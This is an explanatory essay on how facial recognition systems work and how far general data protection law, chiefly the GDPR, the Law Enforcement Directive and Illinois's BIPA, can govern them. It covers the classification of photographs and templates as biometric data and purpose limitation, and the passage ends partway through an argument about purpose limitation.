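# The limits of general data protection law for facial recognition

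## How facial recognition works and what data protection law asks of it

Facial recognition software compares images of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border posts to check passports, shops to spot people they have banned, and police forces to identify people in recordings. General data protection law is older than all of these uses. It governs personal data, or information about an identifiable person, whatever the technology, and it works mostly through broad principles: whoever uses the data must have a lawful ground, state a purpose, take no more data than the purpose needs, and tell the people concerned. The best-known law of this kind is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Scholars, regulators and campaigners disagree about whether such principles can govern facial recognition,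 and much of the disagreement depends on the technical questions of what the software computes, from whose faces, and when.

### One face through a system

A camera at the entrance to a railway station films a woman walking in. Each frame holds about 2 million pixel values, most of which show floor, walls and other people. The software reduces the frame in steps. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, by the Brazilian computer scientist Nina da Hora (2026), describes these steps and gives figures for a typical current system.

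In detection, a program finds a face in the frame and marks five points on it, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. In alignment, it rotates and scales the cropped face until those points sit in standard positions, producing a square image of 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network then converts the image into a list of 512 numbers called a template, or sometimes a faceprint. Finally, the software compares the template with a stored one and produces a similarity score.

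Comparison is by far the fastest step. *CipherFace* (2025), a proposal for running facial recognition on encrypted data, reports that with a widely used network called VGG-Face, it takes about 1.2 seconds to detect, align and convert a face into a template, after which the system can make about 800 comparisons a second. Templates also take up little space. In *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a surveillance system for live camera feeds, a 512-number template takes up about 2 kilobytes, so templates for a million people fit into about 2 gigabytes. Once an operator has converted a set of photographs, it can search them repeatedly with very little further computation.

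The network learns from examples how to make templates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that developers show the network pairs of images and adjust its parameters, typically tens of millions of numbers, to raise the similarity score when the images show the same person and lower it when they show different people. After enough repetitions, the network can compare people who were not in the examples. The earliest automatic system, which Takeo Kanade built for his doctorate some fifty years ago, compared the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. The numbers in a modern template have no such plain meaning, so a person who reads her own template will learn nothing from it.

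### What the threshold does

Many systems score likeness by cosine similarity. For two templates x and y the formula is

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator multiplies each number in one template by the corresponding number in the other and adds up the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two templates, where a template's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means that the two templates point in exactly the same direction.

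In a simplified example, templates have three numbers instead of 512. The system has stored (6, 3, 2) for a woman called Ana. This template has length √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7, as do all the others in this example. A clear new photograph of Ana gives (6, 2, 3), which scores (36 + 6 + 6) / 49 = 0.98. A dim photograph of her from the side gives (3, 2, 6), which scores 36/49 = 0.73. Ben, who looks rather like her, gives (3, 6, 2) and scores 40/49 = 0.82. Carla gives (2, 3, 6) and scores 33/49 = 0.67.

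The system declares a match when the score exceeds a threshold. It can produce a false match, where it accepts a different person, or a miss, where it rejects the right one.

| Threshold | Accepted as Ana | False matches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | all four images | Ben, Carla | none |
| 0.70 | both images of Ana, Ben | Ben | none |
| 0.80 | Ana's clear image, Ben | Ben | Ana's dim image |
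| 0.90 | Ana's clear image | none | Ana's dim image |

No threshold gets all four right, because Ben scores higher than Ana's own bad photograph. Raising the threshold removes false matches but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better image or a better network reduces both kinds of error.

Thresholds vary widely in practice. *City Sentinel* declares a match above 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people at mass gatherings, uses 0.72, although both apply cosine similarity to 512-number templates from the same family of networks. *Drishti* bases its threshold on a test of 200 pairs of images, in which 93% of the declared matches were correct and the system found 81% of the true matches. This is a small test for a system that searches up to 50,000 templates at a time.

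The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, noted in the first version of its *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022) that either the developer or the user can set the threshold for a match. A dispute between the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Amazon shows what can happen when neither takes responsibility for that choice. The ACLU ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's Rekognition service, which matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that the testers had kept the default threshold of 80%, while its documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that the product itself was the problem because it had a dangerous default and little guidance.

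Facial recognition errors are now rare under good conditions. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best commercial system tested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as of March 2026 missed one true match in 500 when comparing pairs of mugshots, at a threshold that allows one false match in a million. A leading system missed about one in 30 when comparing a kiosk photograph with a gallery of visa pictures, and surveillance footage is harder still. False match rates at the same threshold can also differ between groups. The top system of March 2025 made a false match about once in 15,000 comparisons for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about once in 50 for West African women over 65. Estimates for such narrow groups are noisy, and wrongly labelled photographs may inflate them. The chief scientist of one leading company puts the gap between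 racial groups in practice at a factor of about 1.5, but researchers agree that the differences exist.

### Verification, identification and categorisation

Verification compares one face with one stored template to confirm a claimed identity, as passport gates and phones do. The person usually knows about it and cooperates, which is one reason accuracy is high.

Identification compares one face with a gallery, a stored set of templates, to find out who the person is. A police gallery of wanted people is called a watch list. Live facial recognition runs these searches on passers-by as they appear on camera, while retrospective recognition runs them later on recordings. Unlike in verification, the expected number of false matches grows with the size of the gallery. At a threshold that lets through one false match in 33,000 comparisons, a search among 33,000 strangers produces one false match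 on average, and a search among 1.6 million produces nearly fifty. Operators of large galleries therefore set stricter thresholds or have a person review the results.

Slides from 2025 by Patrick Grother of NIST compare searches with and without a score threshold. Without one, an investigator looks through up to eight ranked candidates, whose scores begin 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626 on a scale that goes above 1. With a threshold of 3.0, only the top candidate remains, and the second misses by 0.002. A search without a threshold fills its list whether or not the person is in the gallery, so the outcome depends on what the investigator does next. Police in the United States arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after a search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face returned him as a candidate. They had no corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail.

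The EDPB counts following one person through a crowd as identification, even if the system never links the face to a name or other civil identity.

Categorisation estimates a trait such as age or sex from a face without identifying the person. Kak (2020), in *Regulating Biometrics*, uses the historian Jane Caplan's words to describe the shift from identification to categorisation, as a move from "What person is that?" to "What type of person is that?" Some of these estimates have little scientific basis. The Berlin Group's *Working Paper on Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), written by data protection regulators and independent experts from several countries, concludes that systems claiming to read emotions "do not and cannot work". A Brazilian clothing chain used one to analyse customers' facial reactions to its goods, and was fined $58,700 for collecting the data without consent.

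The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, finds no agreed definition of the term, and the choice of definition affects which systems a law covers. One bill before Congress would include systems that infer emotion or associations from a person's face, head or body, while another would cover only systems that identify people and verify identity. A broad definition can unintentionally cover a phone's unlocking feature, and a narrow one excludes cameras that estimate a shopper's age. The GDPR's definition of biometric data draws a similar line, because it depends on whether the processing allows or confirms unique identification.

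### Training, gallery, search

Facial recognition systems take in faces at three points, often from different people each time. The Berlin Group insists that every step involving personal data needs its own legal basis.

Developers need many images of many people to train a model. One academic collection, MS-Celeb-1M, contains ten million images of about 100,000 public figures. Companies such as Meta and Google have used photographs that users uploaded and labelled, in sets that may exceed 100 million images. A person in a training photograph may never appear in a gallery or be searched for. Once her photograph has helped to set the model's parameters, the developer may have no further use for it.

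Operators build galleries to make particular people findable. The images may come from mugshots, driving licences, a casino's list of banned customers or, as with the US company Clearview AI, the open web. Finding someone depends on the link between template and person, which lasts as long as the operator keeps the record.

A search processes the face of whoever is in front of the camera or in the recording. Some systems discard this image at once. Others keep it and add it to a gallery for later searches. US border authorities photograph travellers on entry and exit, and may keep a citizen's picture for up to 12 hours and a non-citizen's for up to 75 years.

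A single act of recognition can thus involve the data of a celebrity whose pictures trained the network, a suspect in the gallery and a commuter at the station. A rule that protects one of them may not protect the others.

### Where the principles come from

In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a code of fair information practices for computerised records. Under the code, there would be no secret record systems, people could see and correct their records, and organisations would need consent to reuse information for a new purpose. Congress applied these ideas to federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974, and a separate statute covered credit reporting, but neither law covered most private businesses. European countries applied the same ideas to both government and business. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019),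 in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, treat this as the point where the US and European systems diverged.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued non-binding guidelines in 1980 that set out eight principles, including limits on collection, a stated purpose and openness. The Council of Europe's Convention 108, which opened for signature in 1981, was the first binding international treaty on data protection. The EU adopted a Data Protection Directive in 1995 and later replaced it with the GDPR, which kept most of the Directive's substance and raised the fines.

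The GDPR imposes duties on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data, and protects the data subject, the person the data are about. Four of its principles matter most for facial recognition.

- Lawfulness: the controller needs one of six legal grounds, which include the person's freely given consent and the controller's own legitimate interests, provided that the person's rights do not outweigh them.
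- Purpose limitation: a controller that collects data for a stated purpose may not use them in a way incompatible with it.
- Data minimisation: the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs.
- Transparency: the controller must tell people that it collects their data, who it is and what the data are for, a duty usually known as notice.

The GDPR also forbids processing special category data, such as data on health or religion and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, unless a listed exception applies. Hoofnagle et al. stress that a controller that has obtained consent must still follow the other principles, including keeping to its purpose and limiting the data it collects.

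The 1973 code was written for an office that keeps a file on someone. A camera makes the file without the person and the office ever dealing with each other. The EDPB therefore warns police forces to work out, before they start, whether and how they can honour people's rights.

Police work on crime falls outside the GDPR. The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive covers it, and each member state has to turn the Directive into national law. Article 10 allows police to process biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary. The EDPB reads "strictly necessary" as "indispensable", which excludes general or systematic processing. It also regards any processing of biometric data as a serious interference with fundamental rights, even when no match results.

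Unlike general data protection law, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 is a short statute that covers only biometric data, and it applies to private companies. According to *Protecting Persona Biometric Data* (Hogenhout and Wangmo, 2025), its main requirements are that companies obtain informed written consent before collecting the data and do not profit from it. The Act also allows individuals to sue for damages.

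### The dispute

Hogenhout and Wangmo hold that loopholes and ambiguities in existing privacy laws leave people exposed, and they want legislators to treat control over one's face as an inalienable right. Their survey of national laws should be read with care, since it puts all facial data in the GDPR's special category, where many ordinary photographs do not belong. Da Hora objects to converting a living face into a template, which institutions then treat as the authority on who someone is. She argues that better accuracy or fairer calibration would not remove this harm, and she calls for abolition. If she is right, principles about purpose, quantity and notice do not address the harm, because they regulate how templates are handled but accept that templates will be made. However, her paper critiques a method and does not examine whether a regulator who applied the GDPR strictly would allow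 a given system to run.

Others reply that the principles work when someone applies them. The Dutch data protection authority warned a supermarket that scanned every visitor against a list of banned people, and considers live facial recognition for security unlawful apart from rare exceptions. The Swedish authority fined a school on the ground that pupils could not validly consent. In its 2022 comments on the EDPB's draft, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, called the Law Enforcement Directive "the key instrument" against police abuse of biometric data and complained that member states had ignored it. The record under the 1995 Directive gives this view some support. According to Hoofnagle and his co-authors, few companies obeyed that directive because the fines were paltry, such as the €150,000 maximum that the French authority imposed on Facebook in 2017. Still, a handful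 of decisions against shops and schools shows only that the principles can forbid some uses, not how well they would work against a controller with a stronger justification and better lawyers.

When the EDPB adopted its final guidelines in May 2023, it insisted that police use facial recognition only in strict compliance with the Directive, and it repeated an earlier call for outright bans on some uses. The draft guidelines had listed the practices it wanted banned, including the remote identification of people in public places and police use of databases built by scraping photographs indiscriminately. The call for bans may reflect doubt that case-by-case assessment would stop these practices, though regulators may also want a ban simply because it is easier to enforce.

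The disagreement comes partly from the law's wording. Hoofnagle and his co-authors describe parts of the GDPR as vague and aspirational. Terms such as "necessary" and "compatible" allow an old law to cover new technology, but they also give the technology's owners room to argue about how the law applies. The disagreement also arises because people use the word "failure" for three different things.

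A gap in scope exists where the law does not cover the act. From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in its stores. Acting on false matches, staff confronted customers and searched an eleven-year-old girl. No general federal data protection statute required the company to show a lawful ground before scanning anyone, so stricter enforcement of data protection principles would not have helped. Regulators later used consumer protection law to bar the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

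A gap in fit exists when the law covers an act but its test does not constrain it. Suppose a national parliament copies the words "strictly necessary" from the Directive into its police statute and adds nothing. The statute then applies to every search, but the police judge what is necessary. Under the EDPB's draft, such a statute is too imprecise to serve as a legal basis. The remedy is a more exact rule that names the crimes, places or people concerned.

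An enforcement gap exists when a practice continues despite a ban. EDRi says France and Italy have deployed biometric systems in breach of the Directive, in some cases repeatedly. This is the judgement of a campaigning body, not a court. If EDRi is right, the Directive already prohibited these deployments, and a second ban would add little unless a regulator or a court enforced it.

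## When a photograph of a face counts as biometric data

The GDPR protects personal data at two levels. A company can often process ordinary personal data on the basis of its legitimate interests. To process special category data, it needs a listed exception, and the list includes explicit consent but not legitimate interests. Whether a company may collect photographs of faces without asking anyone therefore depends largely on whether the photographs count as special category data.

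### The definition, element by element

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data by four elements, and data must satisfy all of them.

- They are personal data. A count of the faces that passed a camera in an hour does not qualify, because it identifies nobody.
- They result from "specific technical processing". Taking or storing a photograph is not enough, while converting the face into a template is.
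- They relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as the shape of a face or a way of walking.
- They "allow or confirm" the person's unique identification. A search of one face against a gallery falls under "allow", and verification falls under "confirm".

The definition ends with two examples, "facial images" and fingerprint data. Taken alone, the first could make every portrait biometric data. But under Recital 51, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the GDPR, handling photographs "should not systematically be considered to be processing of special categories" of data. Photographs meet the definition only when someone processes them by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication. A recital cannot override an article, but this one is compatible with the definition if "facial images" means images that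 a controller has already processed in this way.

Article 9 currently bans the processing of biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025). Data that make unique identification possible can therefore meet the definition of biometric data without being special category data, if the controller is not processing them for that purpose.

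Suppose a school puts a class photograph on its website. The photograph is personal data because friends and teachers can recognise the children. A company downloads it, and the copy is still ordinary personal data. The company then runs the copy through a neural network, which produces 512 numbers for each face. These numbers are biometric data because they could be used to match the faces. If the company produced them to identify the children, Article 9 also applies, even though the photograph itself has not changed.

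The definition covers systems as different as those that unlock a door with one's face and those that scan a crowd. Gültekin-Várkonyi (2024), in *Navigating data governance risks*, cites the legal scholar Els Kindt's point that the GDPR does not distinguish technically between one-to-one and one-to-many matching. Gültekin-Várkonyi thinks this leaves suppliers of such systems, who tend to think in technical terms, unsure of their duties.

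### Goldenfein's argument about images

The strict rules for biometric data begin to apply when someone makes a template from the photograph. Goldenfein (2024) argues in *Privacy's Loose Grip on Facial Recognition* that this is too late.

On one reading, data protection law treats a photograph as a representation, something that shows a person to a human viewer. Biometric information is separate from the photograph and exists only once somebody processes the image to produce it. Recital 51 of the GDPR is good evidence that EU legislators took this view.

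The second premise is that machines are now the main viewers of online images. Goldenfein takes the idea of the "operational image" from the filmmaker Harun Farocki and the artist Trevor Paglen. An operational image is a step in an automated sequence, whether or not a person ever looks at it. One of his examples, borrowed from the media scholars Mark Andrejevic and Zala Volcic, is a shop whose camera recognises someone on a watch list. The system calls security and locks the doors without anyone needing to see a picture. Goldenfein regards every online photograph as already a biometric sample, because common software can extract a template from any image of a face. He notes that engineers also describe photographs this way.

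If both premises hold, the stricter protection of Article 9 starts too late to cover the collection of the photographs. By the time a company computes its first template, it has already gathered the photographs or bought them from another organisation that never made templates.

Goldenfein traces the mismatch to older techniques. To enrol someone in a fingerprint or DNA database, an official had to take a print or sample from that person, so collection and biometric processing happened at practically the same time. With faces, the two can happen years apart and be carried out by different organisations. For example, a wedding guest photographed in 2012 may be added to a facial recognition gallery in 2026 without ever having had contact with its operator.

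The second premise is technically sound, since a standard network can turn a photograph into a template in about a second. But it does not show that photographs and templates are equally dangerous. An operator can search a million templates almost at once, but cannot search a million photographs for a face until someone has converted them. A legislator could reasonably reserve the strictest rules for that conversion. Goldenfein also accepts that privacy law copes fairly well with finished applications such as police watch lists and identity checks. His complaint is limited to the earlier collection and trade of images.

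### What the lower level still requires

Defenders of the current line can answer that photographs are still protected as personal data. Anyone who copies them from a website needs a legal ground and a stated purpose, must limit how much they collect, and must normally inform the people pictured. If that is right, the law covers the collection, and Goldenfein has shown at most that the law fits it imperfectly.

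This answer depends on two assumptions, and neither is quite secure. The first is that a picture of a face always counts as personal data. Goldenfein describes this as a general presumption on which authorities give conflicting advice. The UK Information Commissioner's Office has advised that a picture taken in public may not be personal data, even when it shows recognisable faces, as long as nobody later uses it to learn or decide anything about those people. The data protection authority of the German state of Brandenburg holds that a photograph always contains personal data if people in it can be identified. Oxford University tells its staff that whether an image is personal data depends on whether a person is its "focus". A company that collects street scenes in bulk could cite whichever advice suited it.

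The ground of legitimate interests also has some force. When a regulator weighs the two sides, it considers what people could reasonably expect to happen to their data. Goldenfein asks how long people will go on expecting that nobody uses their online photographs to train models or fill databases. He worries that each new scraper makes scraping less surprising, so a test based on expectations protects people less as scraping spreads. A regulator could reply that reasonable expectations are not predictions of what companies will do, and that people do not lose a right because companies often ignore it. The Article 9 ban does not involve this weighing, so it matters when a photograph falls under the ban.

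Another objection to treating every photograph of a face as special category data is that the ban on processing such data would cover many ordinary uses. A football club with a team photograph on its website, a company that stores customers' holiday pictures and a museum that digitises old street scenes would each need explicit consent or another listed exception. Most could not get consent from everyone pictured, and few of them threaten anyone's anonymity. Family albums and newspapers are weaker examples, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity and requires member states to accommodate journalism.

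An intermediate position is that a photograph could become biometric data when it is collected if the collector intends to make templates from it. This would cover a company that scrapes pictures for a face search engine, but not the football club. However, it would not cover an organisation that gathers faces and passes them on for others to process, which is the part of the trade that worries Goldenfein most. It would also require regulators to prove the collector's intent. Still, an Australian regulator has reasoned in almost this way.

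### The survey tablets

7-Eleven put tablets in its Australian convenience stores on which customers could rate their visit. Goldenfein recounts that each tablet also photographed the customer's face without clear notice. The system estimated the customer's age and sex, then made a template of the face and compared it with the others from the same 24 hours. If the same face appeared several times, the system flagged the answers as possibly not genuine.

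The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) rejected the company's argument that it held no personal information because it had no interest in who anyone was and the system blurred the pictures whenever staff viewed them. The OAIC found that the system singled people out, even without names, because it had to compare each face with all the others and give each a unique identifier to spot repeat visitors. It also held that the raw photographs were biometric information, because the company had collected them for biometric identification.

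That second finding comes close to what Goldenfein wants, but he considers it an outlier that owes more to confusion than to a worked-out position, and he notes that the OAIC has not repeated it in later facial recognition cases. But the reasoning is easier to defend than he allows. A tablet that photographs customers to match them uses the picture only to make a template, so it makes little sense to treat the two as different kinds of data.

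In Illinois, by contrast, BIPA excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers but applies once a company derives biometric information from a face, whether or not the company knows the person's name. TikTok argued that the facial landmarks it collected for video filters and for estimating users' demographics were anonymous, and later settled for $92 million. The settlement is not a ruling on that argument, but it indicates that companies cannot count on anonymity to protect them under the statute. BIPA does not cover someone who only copies photographs, whereas the GDPR would at least require that person to show a legal ground.

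### Templates without names

In Europe, the tablets' age and sex estimates alone would not have fallen under Article 9, because categorising people does not aim to identify them uniquely. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video surveillance give the example of a shop that adjusts its advertisements to customers' age and sex. Article 9 does not apply as long as the system makes no templates to recognise individuals.

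A camera that estimates age may process biometric data as defined in Article 4(14). Its network converts a face into numbers to produce the estimate, and if these are detailed enough to tell two people apart, they would allow identification even though nobody uses them for it. The ordinary rules on legal grounds and notice apply whether or not the data are biometric. But a camera that estimates ethnic origin also falls under Article 9, which separately lists data revealing racial or ethnic origin, even if they are not biometric.

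The tablets' templates are harder to classify. Regulators once doubted that a template without a name was personal data, and in 2003 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, suggested that templates stored without images were not. By 2012 it had decided that biometric data are personal "in most cases", though Goldenfein observes that it gave little explanation.

Deleting a person's name from a stored face template hides her identity only from those who have no other picture of her, and for most people pictures are easy to find. In the earlier example, Ana's stored template was (6, 3, 2). If her name is deleted from the record, someone who has the template and the same software can still find a clear photograph on her public profile and convert it to (6, 2, 3). The two templates score 0.98 when compared, which links the stored one to Ana's name again.

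A nameless template is normally both personal and biometric data. Whether it is also special category data depends on how one reads "uniquely identifying". Goldenfein, following the legal scholar Bilgesu Sumer, reads the phrase narrowly, as requiring a clear connection to a particular, already identified person. The EDPB reads it more broadly. In the same 2020 guidelines, it considered a shop that stores templates to recognise returning visitors, and concluded that this is biometric identification from the start. The example does not require the shop to learn anyone's name. Article 9 therefore covers the survey tablets on the EDPB's reading but not on the narrow one.

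The wider reading fits the reasons for having a strict rule. Goldenfein himself reports that regulators came to see biometric data as sensitive because people cannot change or delete their faces, and because a system can use the data to track someone from place to place without learning their civil identity. On the narrow reading, a shopping centre could follow a woman through its shops for a year and avoid the ban as long as it never looked up her name. However, the EDPB's guidelines do not bind courts, and a company would have an arguable case for the narrow reading.

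### The passer-by whose template lasts a second

Live facial recognition makes a template of everyone who walks past, and many systems delete it almost immediately if it matches nobody on the watch list. An operator can argue that its purpose was to identify only the people on the list. If that argument were accepted, Article 9 and its police equivalent would protect the people on the list but not the thousands scanned to find them.

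The High Court and the EDPB have both rejected the argument. In *Bridges v. South Wales Police*, a challenge to the force's live scanning, the High Court considered UK provisions that use the same phrase about unique identification. It held in 2019 that the software could not compare a passer-by with the list without first singling her out, and that this counted as unique identification, however briefly the data existed. The Court of Appeal later ruled against the force on other grounds. The EDPB reached the same result for private operators, using the example of a hotel that scans all its guests to greet a few important ones. Although the important guests had agreed, the EDPB considered the system unlawful unless the other guests had also given explicit consent.

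The template exists only briefly, which reduces the risk of theft and later reuse. This affects whether the processing is proportionate, but the data belong to the special category for as long as they exist. The High Court placed facial recognition somewhere between photographing people in public and taking their fingerprints. Goldenfein sees this as a sign that the existing categories fit facial recognition badly, but the court had little trouble applying them.

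### One database, three classifications

Clearview AI copies photographs from the open web and computes a template for every face in them, so clients can search by face. Regulators on two continents have had to classify the resulting data.

According to Goldenfein, the French authority CNIL found in 2021 that Clearview's photographs were personal data as soon as someone could recognise the person in them. The CNIL also argued that Clearview's ability to compare pictures made people identifiable, which he finds somewhat circular. But he reports that the data were not special category data, because Clearview itself carried out no specific operation to identify anyone uniquely. The company could therefore, in principle, have relied on legitimate interests, but this failed because people who put pictures online could not reasonably have expected them to end up in a face search engine for the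 police. In Australia, the OAIC classified the templates as sensitive because the definition there includes biometric templates whether or not anyone uses them to identify a particular person.

The French order is weak evidence that such templates fall outside the special category. The CNIL's public announcement described the breach as the collection and use of biometric data without a legal basis, contrary to Article 6, which lists the six ordinary grounds. An authority that finds no ground under Article 6 does not need to consider Article 9.

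In 2024 the Dutch authority found that Clearview had broken Article 9 as well as Article 6, and it compared the company's codes for faces to fingerprints. Its disagreement with the French authority is more telling than the Australian one, because the French and Dutch authorities were applying the same regulation to the same database, whereas Australia's statute is worded differently. The Dutch classification is more convincing. Clearview makes the codes so that its clients can identify people, and it would be odd if a company could avoid Article 9's ban by leaving the identification to its customers.

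All three authorities found that Clearview had acted unlawfully, which supports those who say that the basic principles are sufficient. Whether a photograph counts as biometric data would matter more for a company with a better case, such as one that searched only pictures of public figures and could argue that they should expect it. A regulator would have to weigh that argument under the approach Goldenfein attributes to the CNIL, whereas under the Dutch approach the company would need an exception from the Article 9 list.

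### The proposed exemption for verification

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws that would change what the definition and the ban cover.

The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that the GDPR would no longer cover pseudonymised data, from which the holder has removed names and other direct identifiers. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, chose to keep the definition's wording and add rules on pseudonymisation instead. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the same text as containing a "relative" definition, under which data may be personal for one holder and not for another. A company that holds templates without names could try to argue under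 such a rule that they are not personal data, though the ease of matching a template to a public photograph would weaken that argument.

The other change exempts verification under the person's own control from the Article 9 ban. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed the exemption in a joint opinion in February 2026, as SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that the two bodies wanted the accompanying recital to state that controllers should use less intrusive methods where reasonable.

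A draft negotiating position of June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the exemption and included wording of that kind. It also explained what "sole control" means. The person must be able to decide when and how anyone uses her biometric data for verification, and the controller must have no technical capacity to read the data in decrypted form or to use them beyond the comparison itself. Two arrangements would qualify:

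- the template stays on the person's own device;
- the controller stores it in encrypted form, and only the person holds the key.

The exemption would not cover an employer that keeps readable templates of its staff on a server to open the office doors, even though the system only verifies identity. It would also not cover any system that searches a gallery. The exemption would therefore add to the GDPR the distinction between one-to-one and one-to-many matching that Gültekin-Várkonyi found missing, and it would relax the rules only for some one-to-one matching, which is the safer kind.

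Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's final position on 21 October 2026. The late changes that Rijo describes concerned trade secrets and a report on the burden for small companies, so the exemption in the June draft probably survived, though its exact wording may have changed. Before the exemption can become law, the European Parliament must adopt its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and then negotiate a final text with the Council.

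## Purpose limitation and the reuse of stored faces

An employer that keeps face templates of its staff on a server to open the office doors could also use them to identify the same people in footage of a picket line, without taking new photographs. The principle of purpose limitation is supposed to prevent this kind of reuse. It does not forbid every new use of old data, so most disputes about stored faces are about how far a controller may depart from its original purpose.

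### What the rule requires

Purpose limitation has two parts, which SCL's *Article 29 Data Protection Working Party Opinion on Purpose Limitation* calls building blocks. A controller must not use personal data in ways incompatible with the purposes it was collected for, and those purposes must be "specified, explicit and legitimate". The Article 29 Working Party explained these three terms in a 2013 opinion, which remains the regulators' fullest guidance even though it interprets the older Directive.

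- Specified: the controller settles the purpose no later than the moment of collection, and precisely enough for others to tell which uses fall within it.
- Explicit: the controller states the purpose so clearly that the people concerned and the regulator understand it in the same way.
- Legitimate: the purpose complies with the law as a whole, including employment and consumer law. It is not enough to have one of the GDPR's six legal grounds.

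A new purpose is not automatically incompatible with the original one. The Article 29 Working Party (2013) acknowledged that data may turn out to be useful for purposes nobody specified at first, and it described purpose limitation as a balance between predictability and flexibility.

The GDPR puts the compatibility test in Article 6(4). According to the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a controller does not need the test if the person consents to the new purpose. Nor does it need the test if the new processing rests on an EU or national law that is necessary and proportionate to protect one of the aims in Article 23(1), such as public security or the prosecution of crime. In all other cases the controller must consider five factors:

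- (a) any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- (b) the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller;
- (c) the nature of the data, especially whether they are special category data or concern criminal offences;
- (d) the possible consequences for the person;
- (e) safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The list of factors in Article 6(4) is not exhaustive, and the regulation does not specify how much weight each factor carries. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a practising lawyer's guide, describes the test as stricter when the consequences are more serious. The controller carries out the test itself, and a regulator may never review the result.

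The wording requires the controller to compare the new purpose with the one for which it initially collected the data. This limits function creep, because the controller cannot reach a distant purpose through a series of small steps, each compatible with the last.

### A gym's photographs, reused twice

Suppose a gym photographs each of its 3,000 members when they join. When someone swipes a membership card, the member's picture appears on a screen, and the receptionist checks that nobody has borrowed the card. The gym needs this check to run its membership contracts, and it tells members this.

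After two years the gym has expelled 40 people for theft or harassment, and some of them come back using friends' cards. The gym buys software that turns the photographs of these 40 people into templates and checks the face of everyone who walks in against them. A year later, police investigating a burglary down the street ask for all 3,000 photographs to search for a man filmed by a doorbell camera.

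| Factor | Spotting the 40 banned members | Giving the police all 3,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Link | Close: both purposes concern who may enter | Weak: the burglary has nothing to do with membership |
| (b) Context | Members expect the gym to enforce its bans, but perhaps not to scan everyone | Customers do not expect a gym to supply faces for a police search |
| (c) Nature of the data | Ordinary photographs become templates for identification | The gym sends ordinary photographs, but the police will make templates from them |
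| (d) Consequences | A false match leads to an embarrassing refusal at the door | A false match can lead to questioning or arrest |
| (e) Safeguards | Staff check each alert, and the system at once deletes the templates of people who are not on the list | The gym has no control over the copies |

The gym could argue with some confidence that spotting banned members is compatible with checking cards, since only the nature of the data weighs clearly against it. But even if the new use is compatible, the gym must still comply with Article 9, because the system makes a template of every visitor's face to identify the banned ones. Like the hotel in the EDPB's example, the gym would need explicit consent from every visitor. If the receptionist instead kept a sheet with the 40 photographs under the desk and compared faces by eye, Article 9 would not apply and the gym would probably be within the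 law. Article 9 therefore restricts the gym far more than purpose limitation does.

The result would be different if the gym had originally relied on consent. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project that wrote data protection guidelines for researchers, explains that consent is always given for specified purposes, so any purpose beyond them counts as incompatible. The gym would have to ask its members to consent to the new purpose.

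Handing over all 3,000 photographs fails on almost every factor, though a smaller disclosure might not. Under Recital 50, as reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, a controller has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes and sending the authorities the relevant data "in individual cases". If a member steals from a locker, the gym may send the police his picture. The recital does not cover handing over all 3,000 photographs, because nearly all of them show people with no connection to the burglary.

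If the police return with a court order, the gym's own assessment no longer matters. The test is then whether the law behind the order is necessary and proportionate, which a gym manager can hardly judge. Once the police hold the photographs, the Law Enforcement Directive governs what they do with them.

### The case that the principle is weak for faces

The argument against relying on purpose limitation has four premises:

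- A controller can state its purpose so broadly that almost any search falls within it.
- A gallery built for one kind of search works just as well for others.
- A legislature can authorise a new purpose, and the compatibility test then drops out.
- People cannot see when someone reuses their faces, so they have no reason to complain.

If all four are true, purpose limitation mainly constrains controllers that are willing to comply. Each is partly true, but there is an answer to each.

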